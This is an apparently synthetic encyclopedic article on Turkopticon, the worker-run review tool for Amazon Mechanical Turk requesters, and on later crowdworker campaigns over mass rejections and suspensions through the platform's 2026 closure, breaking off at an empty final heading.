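# The influence of M. Six Silberman's Turkopticon and crowdwork advocacy on worker-centred computing

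## How Turkopticon let workers review employers, and where reviews fell short

Turkopticon began in 2008 as a website and browser extension that let workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk review the people who hired them. Amazon ran Mechanical Turk from November 2005 to 30 September 2026 as a marketplace for crowdwork, which is paid work split into tasks and offered online to a large, scattered pool of workers. Lilly Irani and M. Six Silberman built Turkopticon as graduate students at the University of California, Irvine. Irani had recently come from Silicon Valley and later taught communication at the University of California, San Diego. Silberman became the tool's lead programmer, wrote a doctoral dissertation about it, and later worked for IG Metall, the German metalworkers' union.

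Turkopticon is part of the history of worker-centred computing, which is research and software that start from the needs and aims of the workers a system affects, not only those of its owners and clients. Irani and Silberman's 2013 paper about the tool drew attention: it won a best-paper award at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, and was assigned in several university courses. Turkopticon's influence on later software, campaigning and policy is harder to establish, and any assessment has to start from what the tool did for workers and what it could not do.

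### A job on Mechanical Turk

Requesters were the people and organisations that posted tasks on Mechanical Turk and decided whether to pay for the results. They ranged from graduate students running surveys to LinkedIn, which used the site to transcribe business cards. Each task was called a HIT, short for "Human Intelligence Task". A worker might find pictures of an estate agent for four cents, or type out the text in an image for one cent. Silberman and Irani write in *Operating an employer reputation system*, their account of Turkopticon's first seven years, that most HITs paid less than 50 US cents. Workers had to agree that they were independent contractors, with no right to a minimum wage.

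To post a job, a requester wrote instructions, set a reward and filtered workers by country, test results or record on the site. Small requesters did this through a web form, while large ones wrote software that posted hundreds of thousands of HITs and judged the answers without anyone reading them.

Workers chose from a list that showed each HIT's title, reward and time limit, the number available, and the requester's name. They could preview a task, accept it, and return it if it turned out to be broken or slow. The list did not show how long the work would take or how often the requester refused to pay.

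After a worker submitted a task, the requester had up to 30 days to approve or reject it. If the requester did neither, the system approved the work and paid the worker. Requesters did not have to pay for work they rejected, but they could still keep and use it. Irani and Silberman's 2013 paper *Turkopticon* traced this to Amazon's participation agreement, which gave requesters full rights over submissions whether or not they paid. The agreement required requesters to pay for work done to their "reasonable satisfaction", but it did not define the phrase, and Amazon declined to settle disputes. Requesters also had to give a reason for each rejection, but the site checked only that the box was not empty, so some typed "X" or a full stop.

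Rejection had a legitimate use in discouraging people from submitting junk in the hope of payment, and Silberman and Irani thought it did that fairly well. But requesters also rejected plenty of honest work. A requester's program might give the same photo to two workers and pay both if they agreed. If they disagreed, it would give the photo to a third worker and reject whoever was in the minority, so a careful worker could be rejected after being outvoted by two careless ones. A bug in such a program could cause a mass rejection, in which one requester rejected a large batch of work at once.

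Each rejection also lowered the worker's approval rate, the share of the worker's reviewed tasks that requesters had approved. Other requesters used that rate to decide who could see their HITs. A hypothetical worker with 990 approvals in 1,000 tasks has a rate of 99%. If one requester rejects a batch of 80, the rate falls to 91.7% (990 out of 1,080), and the worker loses access to every HIT with a 95% cut-off. At five cents a task, the lost pay is only USD 4, but getting back to 95% takes 720 approvals in a row, all on tasks from requesters with looser requirements. For a veteran with 99,000 approvals in 100,000 tasks, the same 80 rejections lower the rate only from 99% to 98.9%. Newcomers therefore carried most of the risk, and they were also the least likely to know which requesters to avoid.

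### From class project to working tool

In autumn 2008 Irani posted a task on Mechanical Turk asking workers, commonly called Turkers, what they would put in a "Turkers' Bill of Rights". Irani and Silberman sorted 67 of the answers. In 35 of them, workers said that requesters regularly rejected their work unfairly or arbitrarily. Workers raised faster payment in 26 answers, fair pay in general in 14, unanswered complaints in 8, and a minimum wage or minimum payment per task in 7. Some respondents wanted nothing changed. Silberman's 2015 dissertation, *Human-Centered Computing and the Future of Work*, quotes one who pointed out that workers were independent contractors and could avoid requesters they disliked. Answers from 67 volunteers cannot show how common each grievance was across the site, but they supplied the categories for Turkopticon's review form.

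Irani and Silberman used the survey in a class taught by Beatriz da Costa at Irvine, where they planned to hand in drawings of an interface. Da Costa urged them to build a working version, and they did so in 48 hours. They hoped the demonstration would persuade Amazon to add a reputation system to Mechanical Turk itself, so that workers could see ratings of requesters before dealing with them. Amazon never did, and people used the class project instead. Turkopticon, which let workers watch requesters, takes its name from the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates behave because a guard might be watching.

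Reviewers scored a requester from one to five on four criteria: how well the pay matched the time a task took, how fairly the requester approved and rejected work, how quickly they approved and paid for it, and how responsive they were to messages. Reviewers could add a written comment, and often edited a review once they knew whether they would get paid. The browser extension added a small arrow next to each requester's name in the task list, so workers could check reviews while choosing tasks. Pointing at the arrow brought up the four averages, the number of reviews and a link to the full reviews.

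Turkopticon got most of its first reviews through a HIT paid for by Lukas Biewald, co-founder of the crowdwork company later called CrowdFlower. The HIT asked workers about 53 busy requesters, and the 223 responses took the database from two reports to 225 in January 2009. Biewald expected openness to reward good requesters, including his own firm, but by 2016 CrowdFlower had more low ratings on Turkopticon than any other requester.

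Silberman and Irani reported that by January 2016, users had created 56,000 accounts and posted 290,000 reviews of 42,000 requesters, and about 35,000 people had the extension. Far fewer people wrote reviews than read them, with about 1,000 workers posting some 5,000 reviews in an average month. Most of these workers posted one review, while a dozen or so posted more than 50 each. The 290,000 reviews averaged about seven per requester, so the scores of many smaller requesters were based on only a handful of reviews.

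### What the ratings were worth

In *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?*, Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov (2020) tested whether workers' reviews on Turkopticon were any good and whether anyone acted on them. The three economists, then at the University of Minnesota, first created 36 requester accounts on Mechanical Turk. They gave 12 accounts good reviews on Turkopticon, 12 bad reviews and 12 none. Each reviewed account had 8 to 12 invented reviews, modelled on real ones. Over three days in July 2014, the economists posted the same job from each account in turn, an hour at a time. The job paid 20 cents for picking out the alcoholic drinks on a picture of a grocery receipt.

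Across all 72 hours, the well-reviewed accounts received about twice as many submissions as the badly reviewed ones, and the accounts with no reviews received about one and a half times as many. Error rates were similar for all three. The benefit of good reviews over none is less certain. Benson and colleagues put it at about 50% in their introduction, but their estimates imply closer to 35%. The difference is not statistically significant in the full data, and becomes significant only when they drop the last 12 hours and adjust for day and time. The badly reviewed accounts also had unusually poor ratings, with every reviewer giving them the lowest score on every point, as was the case for about 1% of real requesters with that many reviews. Even so, workers clearly read the ratings and acted on them. In a separate survey of 100 workers, 55 named Turkopticon unprompted when asked how they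 judged an unfamiliar requester.

The second experiment tested whether the ratings were accurate. One research assistant used Turkopticon to pick tasks from requesters with good reviews, bad reviews or none. A second assistant, who could not see the ratings, did the work. Well-reviewed requesters rejected about 1% of the work and badly reviewed ones about 7%. Effective pay was USD 2.83 an hour for well-reviewed requesters and just under USD 2.00 for the other two groups, a gap of roughly 40%. The advertised reward would not have helped a worker tell good requesters from bad, since both offered about 28 cents a task on average. Benson and colleagues attribute about a fifth of the pay gap to non-payment and the rest to tasks that took longer.

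The reviews were subjective, but they held information that a worker could not get from the task list. The audit shows that a worker who followed the ratings could find better-paying work, though even this paid far below the US federal minimum wage of USD 7.25 an hour. It does not show that Turkopticon raised pay across the market.

The economists also looked at seven outages of Turkopticon's servers. During the outages, well-rated requesters lost workers if they were little known and gained workers if they were well known. Badly rated requesters saw almost no change, presumably because their workers never checked Turkopticon. Small, honest requesters appear to have gained the most from the tool after the workers themselves.

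Silberman objected to how the team got its first result. By his account, he and Irani had already established in correspondence with one of the economists that Turkopticon was not available for experimental manipulation, though they would share anonymised data if workers did not mind. Then dozens of fake accounts appeared. Some workers thought the whole system was under attack and stopped working, and others spent unpaid hours tracing the pattern. Two Turkopticon moderators complained to the ethics board at the researchers' university, which had approved the study and, as far as Silberman knew, took no formal action. The researchers apologised and paid everyone who had done the task. Silberman and Irani later called the experiment "ethically fraught but instructive", which seems right, because it produced the best evidence that workers relied on the reviews but gave them reason to distrust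 those reviews for three days.

### Complaints about the reviews

Workers' most persistent disagreement was over what the ratings meant. Turkopticon gave no guidance on what earned a five for pay. In late 2013 one worker complained on Reddit that some reviewers would give top marks to a job paying a dollar an hour, so even workers in a hurry had to read the reviews and decide whose standards to trust. Silberman and Irani replied that the vagueness had been useful early on because it prompted workers to discuss what counted as decent treatment. By 2013 veterans had more or less agreed on this, but newcomers had no way of knowing what the agreed standards were. The pay audit is a better defence of the ratings, because it showed that the averages separated good requesters from bad ones, however inconsistent the individual scores were.

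The site also did not check who was writing. Anyone with a working email address could post, whether or not they had worked for the requester or on Mechanical Turk at all, and some requesters reviewed themselves. Volunteer moderators looked for suspicious signs in email addresses and posting histories. The economists' fake reviews accidentally tested that defence, and about 64 hours passed before a worker publicly listed the accounts and called the reviews fake. In 2014 the makers of Dynamo, a site for organising workers, found a way to confirm that someone held a Mechanical Turk account. Turkopticon's users wanted the site to adopt it, but its operators had not done so by November 2015, when one of Dynamo's developers told them that Amazon had disabled the technique.

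Requesters had grievances too, and some were serious. A technical fault in a task could bring a string of bad reviews if nobody fixed it quickly. Some workers threatened to post bad reviews unless requesters paid for work that both sides knew was poor, and Silberman had reports that this sometimes succeeded. In 2013 a worker posted a graduate student's contact details under a review and urged others to report him. The student then received threatening messages, sometimes dozens in a day. Silberman removed the details after a month of emails, a use of his powers that he describes as unprecedented at the time. In another case a worker posted the home address of a company's founder. The site had no explicit rule at the time against posting publicly available personal details. When an employee asked the operators to remove the address, they declined, replying that the disclosure was regrettable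 but the deeper problem seemed to be how the company treated its workers.

Silberman says that most of the ugly exchanges he dealt with involved requesters threatening the operators, and that one led to a formal complaint to the university that hosted the site. That does little for the student. Workers had good reason to want some power over requesters who could take their work without paying. But a site that gives workers this power also needs a dependable way to deal with its abuse, and Silberman and Irani conceded that they had not developed one.

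Much of this was due to limited labour. The moderators were unpaid workers, and Irani and Silberman ran the site alongside their studies and jobs. In early 2015 the review form was still the same as in 2009. Silberman said there were plenty of good ideas for improving it but too little programming time. In 2014 Amazon made a tiny change to its task list's code that broke the extension for everyone. The operators repaired it within a day, but in the meantime some workers stopped taking jobs because they no longer knew whom to trust.

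The operators also held a good deal of power, since they decided what the form asked and whose comments stayed up. One angry reviewer compared the moderation system to a caste system. Silberman and Irani did not really dispute the criticism. They wrote that most platforms, including Turkopticon, worked to some extent like autocratic governments, and that more democratic designs were worth trying. Turkopticon later became a worker-run organisation.

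### Measuring instead of rating

The quarrels over scores and the doubts about fairness both arose because Turkopticon had no access to Amazon's records. Amazon knew exactly how often each requester rejected work, and Turkopticon's fairness score was a substitute for that figure. When Amazon staff called for design suggestions, at least one worker asked the company to publish the rejection figures, but by early 2016 it had not done so.

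In autumn 2015, long discussion with workers on the mailing list led to a design for a new form that would have collected facts wherever possible. Workers would review a particular HIT instead of everything a requester posted, as they had on the old form. They would enter what it paid, how long it took, whether the requester approved it and after how many days. If a HIT paid USD 0.50 and took six minutes, the site could report a rate of USD 5 an hour, without anyone having to argue about whether that deserved a three or a four. The share of reviewers with rejected work would give a rough rejection rate. Separate boxes would flag tasks that were broken, deceptive or against Amazon's terms.

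The new form would not have made reviews fully objective. A slower worker who needs ten minutes for the same 50-cent HIT earns USD 3 an hour, so the average depends on who reports. People whose work a requester has just rejected may also be keener to write a review than people who were paid, which would raise the apparent rejection rate. The form also still asked whether a rejection was fair, which is a matter of judgement. Some veterans worried that a longer form would turn reviewing into "bubble hell" and put people off. As of January 2016, the operators had not launched the new form.

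Collecting the figures automatically would spare workers the typing, but Turkopticon first tried this without asking them. In 2010 an economist persuaded Irani and Silberman to add code to the extension that copied earnings, rejections and completion times from workers' account pages. When workers realised what the code did, they were very uncomfortable with it, and the operators apologised and removed it. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist and frequent requester, later built a separate extension, Crowd-Workers, which used the same kind of account data, to replace Turkopticon's ratings with measurements. Silberman would have welcomed the relief from maintenance work, but in early 2015 he saw little sign that workers had taken it up.

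TurkerView, a later review site for Mechanical Turk workers, put the measuring approach into regular use. Its reviews centred on hourly pay, calculated from completion times. The site closely resembles the 2015 draft, but the resemblance alone does not show that the draft influenced it, since Crowd-Workers shows that the idea was already circulating before the draft.

### Who should run the reviews

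Amazon could easily have solved several of these problems, since it had the rejection data, knew who had worked for whom, and employed people to maintain its software. Silberman and Irani accepted this but did not conclude that platforms should run the reviews. Requesters were Amazon's paying customers, and a platform has little reason to help workers police the customers to whom it sells convenience.

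Building reviews into a platform does not guarantee honest ones, either. Benson and colleagues cite research on oDesk, a freelance marketplace with its own system for clients and workers to rate each other. The research found that scores had risen over time as both sides rated strategically. On Turkopticon, only workers gave ratings, and Amazon did not control them, which may have helped to keep them frank. But operating outside Amazon's control also meant that Turkopticon depended on volunteers, borrowed server space, and a web page that Amazon could change without notice.

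Silberman and Irani sketched some arrangements between a fully independent review site and one run by the platform. A law could make platforms pay for a review system run by a separate body with access to their data, much as newspapers once kept their editors apart from the advertising department. Regulators could require platforms to build in reviews and open them to outside audit. Workers could own the platform, which would remove the conflict of interest. In his dissertation, Silberman leaned towards new marketplaces in which workers hold formal power over design and administration, because he saw practical limits to what any outside review site could achieve.

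In the invented example of the worker with 80 rejections, a review could warn other workers away from that requester, but it could not recover the USD 4, restore the worker's approval rate, or give the worker anyone to appeal to.

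## Dynamo, the worker-run Turkopticon and their campaigns

Turkopticon's reviews could help workers avoid bad requesters, but they did not change Amazon's rules on rejection. To change those rules, workers had to put pressure on Amazon together, and Mechanical Turk gave them no way to contact one another or agree on demands. Dynamo, a 2014 website for planning joint campaigns, was a first attempt to provide one. Turkopticon began its transition to a worker-run organisation in 2019.

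### Dynamo

In *We Are Dynamo* (2015), Niloufar Salehi, Irani and colleagues describe how they built the site and what happened on it. Salehi led the work at Stanford University. Their co-authors included two Mechanical Turk workers, Kristy Milland and a person who went by the name Clickhappier, but not Silberman.

The team spent more than a year on workers' forums and talked with over 100 workers. They found that workers already acted together when nobody was likely to object. Members of one forum raised about USD 200 to give a child in a struggling family a Christmas. Anything that needed general agreement was much harder. Workers on different forums had different ideas of what made a good worker, and they called the worst quarrels between forums "mega-drama". Most workers thought a union was impractical, because people came and went within weeks, a job could last minutes, and many had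 chosen the work for its independence. Some also feared that higher pay would drive requesters away, or that Amazon would blacklist anyone who agitated.

Dynamo's sign-up process was meant to address that fear. To join, a worker accepted a HIT that the team had posted on Mechanical Turk for workers with more than 100 approved tasks. The HIT supplied a one-time registration code. Dynamo kept no record linking the code to the worker's Amazon account, and members used randomly generated names such as light_dragonfly. Members could therefore trust that everyone else was a Turker without knowing which one, and old forum feuds were harder to carry onto the site.

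A Dynamo member pitched an idea in no more than 140 characters, and the others voted on it. Once it had 25 votes in favour, and more for than against, it became a campaign, with wiki pages for drafting documents and buttons for signing them. In the first six months, 470 workers registered and discussed 22 ideas, including a worker-run rival to Mechanical Turk, and two of the ideas became campaigns.

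### Guidelines for researchers and letters to Bezos

Dynamo's first campaign was a response to the fake reviews the economists posted on Turkopticon in July 2014. A university ethics board had approved the experiment, and workers concluded that such boards did not understand how research could hurt them. A group of Turkopticon's users and maintainers proposed that workers write their own guidelines for academic requesters. Turkopticon therefore influenced Dynamo directly, both through this campaign and through Irani, who worked on both projects.

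The guidelines ran to 23 pages and covered fair pay, privacy and how researchers should behave in workers' online communities. By the time the paper appeared, 171 workers and 45 requesters had signed them. Their stated goal was for ethics boards to use them when approving studies. They also gave workers a complaints procedure with template emails. Workers were to write first to the researcher, then to the researcher's ethics board, and only in serious cases to colleagues or university administrators.

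Salehi and colleagues saw requesters refer to the guidelines in their HITs, and one worker was pleased to find Dynamo's recommendations on the last page of a survey. The paper gives no example, however, of an ethics board adopting the guidelines or acting on a complaint. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, recalls that "a handful of institutions" embraced fair-pay guidelines, but does not name the institutions or say whose guidelines they were. The evidence supports the claim that Dynamo changed what some researchers did, but not that it changed how universities approved research.

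The second campaign, launched in October 2014, asked workers to write to Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, about who they were and how they wanted to be treated. It was partly a response to press coverage that portrayed workers as downtrodden cogs. After weeks of discussion, only six people had written letters. With the group's agreement, the Dynamo team asked a journalist for advice, set a deadline and sent regular emails to everyone who had voted for the idea. The organisers also raised USD 60 for a HIT that paid workers to read about the campaign for three minutes.

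21 workers posted their letters publicly, and the Guardian, the Daily Beast and two European radio stations covered the campaign. One organiser said that two writers had received personal replies and that Amazon had acted on the organiser's own request. In *If he just knew who we were*, Panteli et al. (2019) analysed the letters alongside posts from the campaign's forum and found that workers could develop commitment even in such precarious jobs. The campaign succeeded as publicity, but requesters could still reject work as freely as before.

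### Keeping a campaign moving

Both campaigns nearly collapsed, and Salehi and colleagues distinguish two causes. "Stalling" is a loss of momentum, often because the next step is unclear or too much for one person. The guidelines stalled half-written until one worker spent twenty hours finishing the first draft. "Friction" is criticism and bad feeling toward the effort, often from newcomers. One worker attacked the guidelines for advising researchers on how to ask workers to download software, which Amazon prohibited.

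Attempts to overcome stalling could cause friction. When the team suggested ending a stalled debate by deleting the disputed section, the person who had written it objected. The prospect of such arguments also discouraged people from acting, which led to more stalling.

The paper credits four kinds of work with getting campaigns through these difficulties. The team set deadlines for arguments. They took steps without waiting for consensus, but promised to undo them if people objected. For example, when nobody had written the section on what to do about violations, the team drafted three complaint emails. Some workers were angry because the drafts seemed to restrict what they could do, but the argument led to progress on the section. The team also kept people hopeful by arranging small, visible successes, such as publication of the guidelines on a well-known academic blog. When someone complained,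 the team restated the complaint in neutral terms and proposed a specific remedy that people could accept or refuse.

Salehi and colleagues argue that software could not have done this work, because it required knowing the people involved and having their trust. Two campaigns are too few to show which of the four techniques mattered, particularly when the people judging the techniques had also used them. The paper is more convincing on how much work it took to organise. Grant-funded researchers had to spend weeks settling arguments even to produce a set of voluntary guidelines.

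Dynamo was supposed to shield workers from Amazon, but it could only admit them through a HIT on Amazon's own site, a weakness that mediation could not fix. *Is Amazon's Mechanical Turk breaking down?*, a student essay on a Harvard website, says that Amazon shut down the account Dynamo used to verify workers. This is thin evidence, though it fits what one of Dynamo's developers told Turkopticon's operators in 2015. Without the HIT, Dynamo could no longer verify that new members were Turkers. The guidelines lasted longer. Turkopticon took over hosting them and offered its committee's help to workers with complaints about academic requesters.

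### Handing Turkopticon to workers

Irani and Silberman had hoped that sharing reviews would build solidarity among workers. In *Turkopticon: From Software to Worker Organizing*, a chapter published in 2025, Irani judged that ten years of reviews had not led to any organised struggle against the rules that caused the harm. Amazon had not changed those rules, while Turkopticon's volunteers burned out. Irani thought Amazon was benefiting from the volunteers' work, because Turkopticon and the forums supported workers and patched up problems that Amazon should have dealt with itself. In Irani's view, reviews helped individual workers but also made a harmful system easier to keep running.

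In 2019 Irani found a grant to rebuild the software so that workers could maintain it, and to hire an organiser. The project invited everyone who had ever contributed to Turkopticon to a series of workshops, and forty workers took part. They and the founders decided to spend the money on training workers and their allies instead of hiring an organiser, since Turkers knew their own workforce best. The Employee Rights Center, a workers' advice and support group in San Diego, mentored the new organisers and handled payments, which the university was badly set up to do.

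Several workshop participants formed a core committee, with members from the United States, the United Kingdom and Venezuela. Their agreed mission was to make Mechanical Turk "a good job" while improving conditions for all workers. Allies such as Irani stayed involved, but only Turkers could vote on key decisions. Turkopticon describes both founders as part of the team that began the change in 2019. According to Irani's chapter, Irani raised the money and brought the first group together, and the workshops included planning for a time when neither founder could maintain the site.

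Sherry Stanley, a worker in rural West Virginia, became the first lead organiser to come from Mechanical Turk. Krystal Kauffman succeeded Stanley, and Krista Pawloski, who had started on the site in 2008, became another lead organiser in 2020.

Giving workers control of the software was harder. The committee moved Turkopticon from university servers to its own, and Irani recruited two workers to learn web programming from a computer science student. They soon found that the site depended on layers of server and network code that would take years to learn. Irani then hired two undergraduates to try to rebuild the site with ready-made tools. Cheap publishing systems such as WordPress suited online shops and paid content better than a review database, and Airtable, a database service, cost too much.

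Volunteer programmers from the Tech Workers Coalition, a network of technology industry workers, eventually took on the job. Turkopticon still relied on outside experts, but they now took direction from the workers who used the site.

Workers also lost pay for every hour they spent organising. In the Tech Workers Coalition newsletter (2021), Stanley appealed for regular donations and wrote that because workers had organised, they were able to get "some response from Amazon".

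### Ten rejections a day

In 2020 the new committee surveyed workers to find an issue on which they agreed. It avoided questions such as a minimum wage, which could have set off another major dispute. An overwhelming majority of respondents said that mass rejections were unfair and had to stop. Stanley had experienced one. After doing about 80 simple tasks for one requester and going on to other work, Stanley found more than 80 rejections on the dashboard. Neither the requester nor Amazon answered Stanley's emails.

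The damage could last a long time, because a rejection stayed on a worker's record indefinitely. Six months after a mass rejection, one worker in Turkopticon's *Managed by code* (2023) had completed thousands of HITs without another rejection but still had not got back to a 99% approval rate.

Workers and sympathetic requesters wrote a petition and published it in 2021 through Coworker.org, a site for workplace campaigns. They asked Amazon to limit how many rejections could count against a worker when a requester rejected everything, suggesting ten a day, and to work with the forums on further solutions. They accepted that some workers did bad work and did not ask for an end to rejections.

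A cap would have made a large difference to newcomers. In the earlier example of a worker with 990 approvals in 1,000 tasks, 80 rejections in one day would have lowered the approval rate to 98% instead of 91.7%, keeping it above a 95% cut-off. The worker would still have gone unpaid, and a requester who spread the same rejections over eight days could still have lowered the rate to 91.7%. The petition asked for a modest technical change that would have cost requesters nothing.

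Pawloski recalled collecting a few thousand signatures and taking them to Amazon. The organisers went to one meeting with a worker who could no longer work on the site because a mass rejection had lowered her approval rate. According to Pawloski, Amazon's staff admitted that the rejections were unfair but said they could not remove them from workers' records. Amazon corresponded and met with the committee over three years but made no commitments.

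The largest test came on 19 August 2022, when a requester called AI Insights posted two batches of simple one-cent tasks. It had a 99% approval rating from an earlier batch, so workers thought it safe. They completed more than 70,000 of the tasks, and AI Insights rejected every one. Turkopticon's *Open Letter to Amazon Mturk*, published about two weeks later, put the number at over 75,000 and reported that the requester's rating had dropped to 5% by the next day. It also quoted Amazon's usual refusal to mediate.

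At a cent per task, the unpaid work came to roughly USD 700 in total. The harm to workers' approval rates was far more serious. Turkopticon's *On the AI insights Issue*, written by Kauffman in April 2023, describes one worker who had lost USD 1.31 and was willing to let the requester keep the money if the rejections were removed from their record. Another worker had started on Mechanical Turk that day.

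Kauffman writes that several Amazon representatives told the organisers the rejections were unfair. AI Insights had made a coding error in its task, rejected the work and then ignored the workers. One representative asked whether Turkopticon knew what name the requester was now using. These admissions come from Turkopticon's account of private meetings, but the organisers published them while still negotiating with Amazon and had little to gain by inventing them.

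More than 40 days after their work was rejected, a few workers found that the rejections had disappeared, although according to Amazon's guide nobody could reverse a rejection after 30 days. The reversals stopped the same day. Turkopticon put out a form to look for a pattern and published the results in *Amazon, we need some answers*. The 35 workers who replied had submitted 3,639 tasks, and four of them had seen reversals, covering 121 tasks (3.3%). The requester's official approval rating had risen by a similar amount, from 5% to 9%. Contacting Amazon or the requester seemed to make no difference, and the organisers never learned which of the two had reversed the rejections.

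The organisers took this as proof that late reversals were possible. At a meeting in March 2023, an Amazon engineer promised to look into a solution. When Turkopticon asked for an update a few weeks later, Amazon said it was "not able to make any retroactive changes". Someone had already made such changes for a few workers, so the refusal looks more like a choice than the result of a technical limit.

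### Restoring suspended accounts

Turkopticon had much more success with suspended accounts. Amazon's software could lock workers out without explanation, which stopped them from working and sometimes from reaching money they had already earned. *Algorithms of Suspicion* (Irani, 2026) describes a mother and son whom Amazon suspended because they worked from the same house and shared an internet connection. Amazon did not reply to the mother's appeal. After Turkopticon took the case to a manager, Amazon restored the accounts and gave the mother a USD 10 gift card for two weeks of lost earnings.

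Larger waves of suspensions followed. From 16 May 2024, Amazon suspended hundreds of workers in the United States. Computer Weekly reported Kauffman's account of a 68-year-old man who could not buy food or pay rent while locked out. During another wave, about 30 workers contacted Turkopticon, which raised money to support them. Pawloski, one of those affected, told 404 Media that her account held up to USD 200 she could not access (*Amazon Turkers Who Train AI Say They're Locked Out of Their Work*).

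By meeting, workers sometimes solved problems that Amazon would not explain. In one case Turkopticon called a meeting of suspended workers, who realised that they had all done the same HIT. No worker could have found that pattern alone, and a review site would not have been designed to detect it. An organiser who already knew the requester got in touch, and the group later celebrated a win.

By 2026 Turkopticon had helped over 1,000 workers overturn mistaken suspensions, according to Pawloski's article in the magazine In These Times, *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race*. This is an organiser's own count, but even a much lower figure would make this the clearest practical gain from the change in 2019. One likely reason Amazon gave way on suspensions but not on rejections is that suspensions were its own decisions. Staff could correct them one at a time, without overruling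 a paying requester or changing a rule for everyone.

### After Mechanical Turk

By 2024 Mechanical Turk was no longer the main place where companies bought data work, and many Turkers also worked on competing sites. That May, Kauffman announced that Turkopticon would serve all data workers worldwide and keep pressing Amazon. Its organisers then joined the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers research their own working conditions.

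Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers in July 2026, as TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) reported. News of the closure broke on 25 August, and Amazon gave no specific reason for it. According to Kauffman, only a fraction of workers saw the banner on the site announcing the closure, and most of those Kauffman encountered learned of it from each other on forums. Amazon's email arrived two days later, about a month before the shutdown.

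Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026) gave requesters until 30 October to approve or reject the last tasks, after which the system would approve the rest. Workers initially had until the same date to check their payment settings, but Amazon later extended this deadline to 30 November. The campaign for a cap on rejections had still not won its demands when Irani's chapter appeared, nine months before the closure, which left no approval rates to repair.

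Turkopticon's organisers helped workers with payment problems and reinstatements until Mechanical Turk shut. Dozens of Turkers contacted Pawloski when they heard about the closure. In September Kauffman urged Americans to press their representatives for federal protection of data workers, arguing that Congress paid attention to AI's effects on ordinary workplaces but overlooked the people whose labour AI depended on. Pawloski's article followed in October, two weeks after the closure. By then Turkopticon held more than half a million reviews of requesters, and its organisers were supporting workers on the platforms that had replaced Mechanical Turk.

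## Research on the people who label machine-learning data

Kauffman argued in 2026 that Congress overlooked the people whose labour AI depended on, a problem computing researchers had been debating for over a decade. Irani and Silberman argued in their 2013 paper on Turkopticon that Mechanical Turk relied on keeping its workers out of sight. Later researchers broadened the study to data work, meaning the labelling, checking, moderating or producing of data used to build and test AI systems. Some built directly on Turkopticon or worked with its founders, while others reached similar conclusions from different starting points.

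### The worker-invisibility argument

Large requesters reached workers through an API, which lets one piece of software request something from another. A programmer could send a photo to Mechanical Turk and get a label back, much as they would request a calculation from a distant server. Amazon sold the site alongside its computing and storage services, and Bezos introduced it to an MIT audience in 2006 as "human-as-a-service". Programmers who buy computing as a service do not need to know who keeps the machines running. Irani and Silberman argued that Mechanical Turk similarly let programmers use people's work without needing to know who did it.

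Treating workers as computation hid the fact that requesters were hiring them. Companies had split data work into small pieces before Mechanical Turk. In the 1980s, DialAmerica sent cards with names on them to people at home and paid them for each phone number they found. US courts decided that these workers were employees entitled to the minimum wage. Mechanical Turk offered similar piecework, but requesters hired workers through a web form or a few lines of code, so they could feel like builders of a clever new system instead of employers responsible for working conditions.

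This distance also kept management cheap. Dahn Tamir, a large-scale requester, told Irani that reading a worker's email cost more than the work itself. The head of a crowdsourcing company treated complaints as a measure of how well his software was working. If many workers disputed a rejection, his team might adjust the program but rarely paid those who had complained. Workers who quit in protest were easy to replace. Requesters could pay only a few cents a task partly because they did not deal with workers individually.

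Irani and Silberman based their argument about workers' invisibility on four years of running Turkopticon, Irani's visits to industry events, and formal interviews with four requesters. This evidence shows how some important requesters thought, but not how much invisibility lowered pay. Irani and Silberman also mentioned a surplus of workers, which would have held pay down even if the workers had been visible to every requester.

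An earlier article, *Ethics and Tactics of Professional Crowdwork* (Silberman, Irani and Ross, 2010), offers a simple reason why computing researchers had paid so little attention to the problem. Most of them were requesters themselves, so they studied how to get better data for less money.

### ImageNet

ImageNet, a database of labelled photographs first published in 2009, illustrates the argument well, although Irani and Silberman did not use it as an example. Fei-Fei Li's team, then at Princeton University, used internet searches to collect candidate photos for thousands of nouns. The team paid Mechanical Turk workers to pick out the photos in each batch that matched a definition. Several workers voted on each photo, and the team collected more votes for categories that people found hard to tell apart.

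In a 2015 talk, Fei-Fei Li said that almost 50,000 people in 167 countries had helped label images for ImageNet. The dataset became a standard test for image recognition. In 2012, a neural network trained on it won the annual ImageNet contest by a wide margin, which helped start the deep-learning boom.

In their 2009 paper, Jia Deng, Li and colleagues named Mechanical Turk and explained the voting, but they did not report who the workers were or what they earned. In the dataset itself, a photo labelled "Burmese cat" has no record of who looked at it or whether anyone thought it was a different breed. Labels that took thousands of hours of human judgement therefore looked like plain fact to people who downloaded ImageNet.

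### The trouble with design

Turkopticon was meant to make workers visible, but its publicity partly obscured them. In *Stories We Tell About Labor*, Irani and Silberman (2016) looked back at 15 news articles about the tool. One headline called it "Union 2.0" and credited the browser plug-in with organising Amazon's workers. On the forums, workers noticed that the articles repeated the same story, in which technologists had created a digital sweatshop and other technologists would now fix it. Irani and Silberman called this the "design savior complex".

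The story left out that workers were already running forums, advising requesters on faulty tasks and writing their own software. In 2013 Irani and Silberman discovered that a worker they came to know as Miku had been running a copy of Turkopticon for times when the main server was slow. Many workers had known about the copy before the founders did.

Even sympathetic coverage could hurt workers. Kristy Milland, who ran the forum Turker Nation, observed that articles about people earning one or two dollars an hour also advertised Mechanical Turk to new requesters, who arrived expecting to pay that little. Those pay figures came from informal surveys by Turkopticon's founders.

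Irani and Silberman blamed a widespread belief that designers create value while other workers merely follow instructions. They admitted that they had described Mechanical Turk in similar terms. The belief also has financial consequences. Investors tend to value a software company more highly than a supplier of temporary labour, so a start-up that depends on crowdwork has good reason to present itself as a software company. Irani and Silberman thought praising workers' creativity was not enough, because companies were already profiting from it.

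Lilly Irani and Silberman asked designers to stop telling stories that valued designers' labour above everyone else's, and to consider teaching, protest and other political work as well as building tools. They had already changed their own practice by refusing to help journalists who would not also talk to workers. When a professor invited them to appear in an online course, they referred him to Rochelle LaPlante, a worker and forum moderator. They also turned down a start-up's offer to buy Turkopticon, on the grounds that workers' reviews gave the site its value. These choices gave workers more of a say in how the public saw them, but there is no evidence that they affected what requesters paid.

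### Measuring pay and conditions

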